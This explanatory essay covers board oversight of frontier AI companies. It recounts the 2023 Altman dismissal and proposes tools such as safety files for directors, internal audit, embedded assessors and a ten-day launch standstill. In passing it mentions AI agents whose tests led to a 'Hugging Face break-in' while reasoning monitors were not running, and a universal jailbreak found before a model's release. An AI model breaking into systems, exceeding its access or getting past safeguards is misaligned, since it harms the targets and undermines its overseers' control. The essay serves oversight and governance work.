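Sutskever wrote his memo about Altman at the independent directors' request, and it included the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. He sent it by disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

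The board voted on 16 November to dismiss Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The next day it announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its ability to do its job (OpenAI, 2023). It also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay at the company.

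### Why did the dismissal last only four days?

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. Murati and other executives gave the board thirty minutes to explain the decision or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. Sutskever testified that the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. He recalled Toner replying that this could be consistent with the company's mission, a view he disagreed with.

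Over that weekend, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America reported. This gave OpenAI's employees somewhere else to work. Nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to quit, including Murati, whom the board had just promoted. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had been trying to save the company from destruction, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). On 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman.

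Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that people carry out whatever the holder of formal authority decides. Their paper also quotes an older definition by the economist Herbert Simon, which describes these four days better. Simon held that a boss has authority because workers permit it, and only within their "area of acceptance", the range of orders they are willing to follow. OpenAI's directors had gone outside that range without realising it. Sutskever had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way".

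### Could the same board have blocked a launch?

On a pessimistic reading, a board's power lasts only until employees and investors object. Both groups generally gain from a successful launch, so a board that blocked an important one might face the same combined opposition. Its directors would also know that most of their predecessors lost their seats.

Another reading is that the fault lay in how the directors went about dismissing Altman. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the board had acted without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. The firm concluded that the dismissal was within the board's discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require it. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". He had relied heavily on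 what Murati told him, and he and the other directors had not discussed interviewing the other people named in his memo.

WilmerHale worked for a committee of the new board, which then expressed full confidence in Altman, and only the summary of its review is public. But Sutskever's testimony supports WilmerHale's criticism of the process, and he had no obvious reason to make his own decision look careless. A slower process might still have failed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he did not know about the dismissal beforehand, according to Courthouse News. Telling him in advance might have won his support, or it might have given Altman's allies a week to organise, which is roughly what Sutskever feared.

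Altman gave a different account at the 2026 trial, calling the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and saying the board had given him little justification, as Quartz (2026) reported. If he was right, his return corrected a mistake, and the staff revolt shows that employees can restrain a board that misuses its power. The revolt would then be a poor guide to what happens when directors have good evidence.

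The board's explanation suggests that its weaker rights had already failed. Toner testified that there was "no single cause" for the dismissal, but a pattern that included Altman's "resistance of board oversight". Directors who believe they are not getting honest information can make little use of a right to review or reverse launches, but they can replace the person who controls the information or resign.

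Blocking a launch should be much easier than dismissing a popular chief executive. The staff would not have to accept a new leader, and a two-week delay would give them little reason to move to Microsoft. The directors could also point to a test result, whereas in 2023 they gave only a general complaint about candour. Some employees would probably agree with them, starting with those who had found the problem. The reading that blames the process therefore seems the most useful for a board in this position, which should have its evidence ready and be willing to explain it to the staff.

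The pessimistic reading is stronger if the chief executive refuses to obey the board. The board would then have to dismiss someone during an important launch, and the chief executive would know how the last attempt ended.

The episode probably also changed how both sides behave. Directors may be more timid after seeing that they can lose their seats for acting. Executives have seen that a board can dismiss a chief executive without warning, so they may bring the board safer proposals. Both changes would reduce the number of interventions, so we cannot tell from the SSC's two formal delays since then which effect was larger.

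## What would make board rights easier to use and to check?

Sending directors the safety file when the chief executive gets it would probably help more than giving them any new power, and it would cost almost nothing. Other proposals would give directors more time, staff to help them read the file, and sources of information that executives don't control. Most of these would slow the company somewhat or make it harder to keep information secret.

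### The same file at the same time

Under this proposal, whoever compiles a model's safety report sends it to the chief executive and the board committee at the same time. OpenAI's framework worked this way until April 2025, and Anthropic had to inform its board before going ahead with a model until February 2026, so both companies would be returning to something they have tried. For training, the safety case would be a suitable document to send. OpenAI thinks structured safety documentation should be required before a frontier run continues, but says it is still building towards full safety cases. It could send each one to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as staff produce them.

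The company could send part-time directors only the files on its most capable models, each with a two-page summary by the safety team, so that they are less likely to be overwhelmed. A harder objection is that staff may write more blandly if they know directors will read the files. It isn't obvious that they would, because they already write for a chief executive who controls their careers.

Directors should also get the unredacted versions of outside risk assessments. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public but a poor one to keep it from directors, who have a duty to protect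 the company's secrets.

### Staff who work for the committee

The SSC's part-time directors have no known staff of their own. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to report the committee's resources in specific numbers that outsiders can track from year to year. At an assumed salary of $1 million a year, ten engineers for the committee would cost $10 million, or 1% of the $1 billion the OpenAI Foundation said in March it planned to spend over the next year.

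The money is therefore a minor problem. Who employs the engineers matters more. If the for-profit company lends them to the committee for a year, they will be checking the work of people they will later report to. The committee would do better to hire them itself, set their pay and decide when they leave. Directors might still come to rely on these staff as heavily as they now rely on management, but the staff would have no stake in a launch.

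### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team inside the company that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. In the risk management model Schuett uses, the teams that build a product are the first line of defence and risk specialists are the second. Internal auditors are the third, and they tell the board whether the other two are working.

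It is more useful for an auditor to check that the company's safeguards operate as described than to repeat Heron's capability tests. For example, Not For Private Gain points out that the monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI has admitted. An auditor who asked for the monitoring logs in June could have found this without understanding the agents' plans.

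The team could also take reports from whistleblowers. In October 2026, three safety employees wrote to the SSC after OpenAI dismissed them. Regular private meetings between the committee and safety staff would let employees raise concerns while they still work at the company.

Schuett lists three limitations: audits add friction, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. Capture seems the most serious of these in a company where nearly everyone owns shares. Hiring an outside firm would help against capture but expose more secrets. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines this trade-off and how often audits should happen. It leaves to future research how internal audit, outside evaluators, safety teams and the board should divide the work.

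### May outside assessors report to the board?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside assessors ongoing access much like an employee's. Sam Altman responded with a similar pledge for OpenAI. Both companies have since given assessors access, on rather different terms.

At OpenAI, at least one assessor can report to the board. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit will give the board's Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings, and can raise concerns with the committee directly if executives don't resolve them. This is especially valuable for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce may not publish those results and the public can't see them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes dispute resolution among the programme's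 protocols, so the other three assessors (METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire) may also be able to take concerns to the committee.

It is unclear whether METR can take a finding to Anthropic's board or to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents METR's arrangement with the company mainly as a form of public accountability. According to a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR's team has company laptops and office space, and Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The article mentions no route to the board, though a sentence in the contract would be enough to add one.

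OpenAI's assessors have less access. Transluce has six weeks and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A worried engineer's account might therefore never become public, which is a good reason to let the assessor repeat it to the SSC.

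The programme has already produced a dispute. On 5 December, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. A board committee could settle such a dispute by reading the agreement and deciding what access the assessor needs.

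Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is the strongest, and directors could partly address it. Giving the board or the trustees sole power to appoint an assessor, cut its access or end its contract would prevent executives from removing an assessor for asking awkward questions. Anthropic's trustees already approve the choice of reviewers for its Risk Reports.

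Directors would also need to know how much an assessor had been able to check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's own report, and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research drew on extensive private data. A director who didn't know this could easily give both the same weight. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026, has defined four levels of assurance for AI audits. A committee could require each assessor to state which level its findings reach.

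### Approval above a threshold

If the committee had to approve only models that cross a dangerous capability threshold, routine updates could go ahead without its approval. The weakness is that somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a board vote had depended on that threshold, executives could have avoided the vote by judging that the models had not crossed it.

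A better rule would require approval unless the company can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical capability. The outside assessor and the committee's chair should also each be able to call for a vote. These changes would mean more votes. If a company launches twelve models a year, and three clearly cross the threshold and two might, the committee would vote five times.

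*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too new for talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that companies don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check. A committee vote could therefore make a guess look like a finding. This is a good reason to publish more of the evidence, as Cotra wants, but a weaker reason not to vote, since without a vote the chief executive makes the same guess alone.

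### A ten-day standstill, day by day

A standstill is a fixed wait between the safety report and the launch. Suppose Heron is due for release on day 0 and may have crossed the cybersecurity threshold. The company's rules require a ten-day standstill and the committee's approval.

| Day | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Head of safety | Sends the full file to the chief executive, every committee member and the outside assessor; engineers freeze the model and its safeguards |
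| −9 | Committee's staff | Confirm that the file is complete, or restart the ten days when the missing pages arrive |
| −8 | Committee's staff and assessor | Start rerunning a sample of the tests and attacking the safeguards |
| −6 | Committee | Sends written questions to the head of safety, with a copy to the chief executive |
| −4 | Head of safety and assessor | Send the answers and the unredacted findings to the committee and the chief executive |
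| −3 | Chief executive | Sends the committee a signed recommendation to launch, or cancels |
| −2 | Committee | Hears safety staff and the assessor without executives present, then votes and records its reasons |
| −1 | Committee's secretary | Sends the decision to the chief executive and the release engineers |
| 0 | Release engineers | Open access if the committee has approved |

If the committee cannot agree or fails to meet, Heron stays on hold. If the committee refuses, it has to say what evidence or safeguard would change its mind, so that the product team knows what to work on.

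Freezing a model's safeguards before the ten-day standstill begins matters as much as the length of the standstill. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final version. A standstill that started once the safeguards were final would have given the institute time to do so.

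Suppose the assessor finds a jailbreak on day −7 and engineers fix it by day −5. If every change restarts the ten-day wait, the earliest launch is day 5, which gives the product team a reason to leave small flaws unfixed. The committee could instead require only a five-day wait for changes that only tighten the safeguards, which would keep the launch on day 0. The committee's own staff should judge whether a change qualifies.

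Emergencies call for different rules depending on what the company wants to do:

- To withdraw Heron, restrict it or pause training, nobody needs permission. On-call staff act and tell the committee within 24 hours. Restarting after a safety pause takes a committee vote, because executives under pressure to resume should not be the only judges of whether the danger has passed.
- To release Heron early, the chief executive must show that waiting would cause serious harm. Criminals might be attacking hospitals through a flaw that Heron can find and repair. Two committee members could approve access by phone for named hospitals and security firms. That access would end after seven days unless the full committee renewed it.
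- The company could never use the emergency procedure to publish Heron's weights, because it couldn't take them back on day 7.

If Heron would earn $3 million a day (another invented figure), the ten days cost at most $30 million, or less if customers buy later. Staff can also prepare the launch in the meantime.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late, which is the best objection to all this. The failures behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. A company could add a similar standstill before staff start using a model and before each major stage of training. Leaving the $2-million-a-day cluster from the earlier example idle for ten days would cost $20 million, but the company could avoid most of that cost by sending the file while an approved stage was still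 running. The file would then lack the last ten days of results, so someone would have to update the directors before the vote.

### Board consent for changes to the framework

These protections would do little if the chief executive could remove them. Anthropic's board already has to approve changes to the company's safety framework, and OpenAI could give the SSC the same right. The usual objection is that approval could delay an urgent correction after an incident. To limit that delay, executives could be allowed to tighten the rules immediately and need consent only to loosen them.

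A board may also approve whatever it receives, as Anthropic's apparently has. The vote would be more useful if management had to list each promise that the new version weakens or removes, and if a weaker rule could not apply to a model already in testing. The second condition would have prevented Anthropic from relaxing a security standard eight days before the company first had to meet it.

Requiring consent would not by itself keep a framework up to date. OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found in September that the text was 17 months old and still described the company as it was before the restructuring. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could set a review deadline, after which no model above a given threshold could launch until the framework had been reviewed.

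### Publishing each use

Publishing how a board uses its powers would not require changing those powers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose details of each delay or halt, what the SSC did when it learned of security incidents, and how directors who sit on both OpenAI boards handle conflicts between the two boards, including actual cases. It has also asked for the private contract and board resolution that define the committee's authority.

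A useful entry could be very short. It might record that between July and September the committee reviewed four models, delayed one by 12 days because of its cybersecurity safeguards, and asked questions that delayed another by five days. The entry should include the number of models reviewed, because a count of delays means little without it. It should also include emergency approvals and overruled objections.

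Companies can reasonably worry that publishing a committee's decisions would expose product plans or make directors less frank. Waiting six months to publish and leaving out names would address most of these concerns. A committee might also order a few harmless delays each year to look vigilant. Outside experts could guard against this by reviewing a random sample of its decisions, including approvals.

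If OpenAI won't publish the committee's records, the states could still check them. The restructuring agreements entitle the attorney general to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, so California could have a qualified expert read the records without making them public.

### Would directors become co-authors of the launch?

Directors who approve Heron may later find it hard to judge the chief executive for launching it. The timetable reduces this problem but does not remove it. The chief executive first signs a recommendation, which records who proposed the launch and why. The committee then decides only whether the company has shown that Heron's safeguards meet its published standard. It does not consider the price, the features or whether Heron is a good product.

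If Heron then causes serious harm, directors who did not vote on it, or the outside assessor, should lead the inquiry. That would be awkward at OpenAI, where nine directors sit on both boards, and the company may need to bring in somebody new. Co-authorship is also partly a benefit, because a director who has to sign the file will probably read it more carefully than one who only receives it.

### Does a delay hand ground to rivals?

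A fixed standstill delays each launch by up to ten days, but it doesn't reduce the number of models a company can release, because staff can work on the next model while the committee reads about the last one. A company could lose some customers to the delay when competitors release new models every few weeks, but companies have recently accepted longer delays. As Cotra notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety, and OpenAI's halt in August lasted two weeks.

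One company's example can also put pressure on others. Mowshowitz reports that Altman made his pledge on assessors in response to Anthropic's, though the pilot that followed fell short of it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than he had promised. So rivals may match a pledge more readily than they carry it out. A common rule would be more reliable. Six companies are due to receive minimum standards for internal controls in January 2027, and these could include the same standstill for all of them.

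Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops, the least careful developers will set the pace. This argument is much stronger against a delay of several months than against a shorter one. Directors should be able to consider it, even at OpenAI, where they may consider only the mission when deciding safety matters. But the chief executive should have to make the argument in writing, with evidence of what a rival is about to release.
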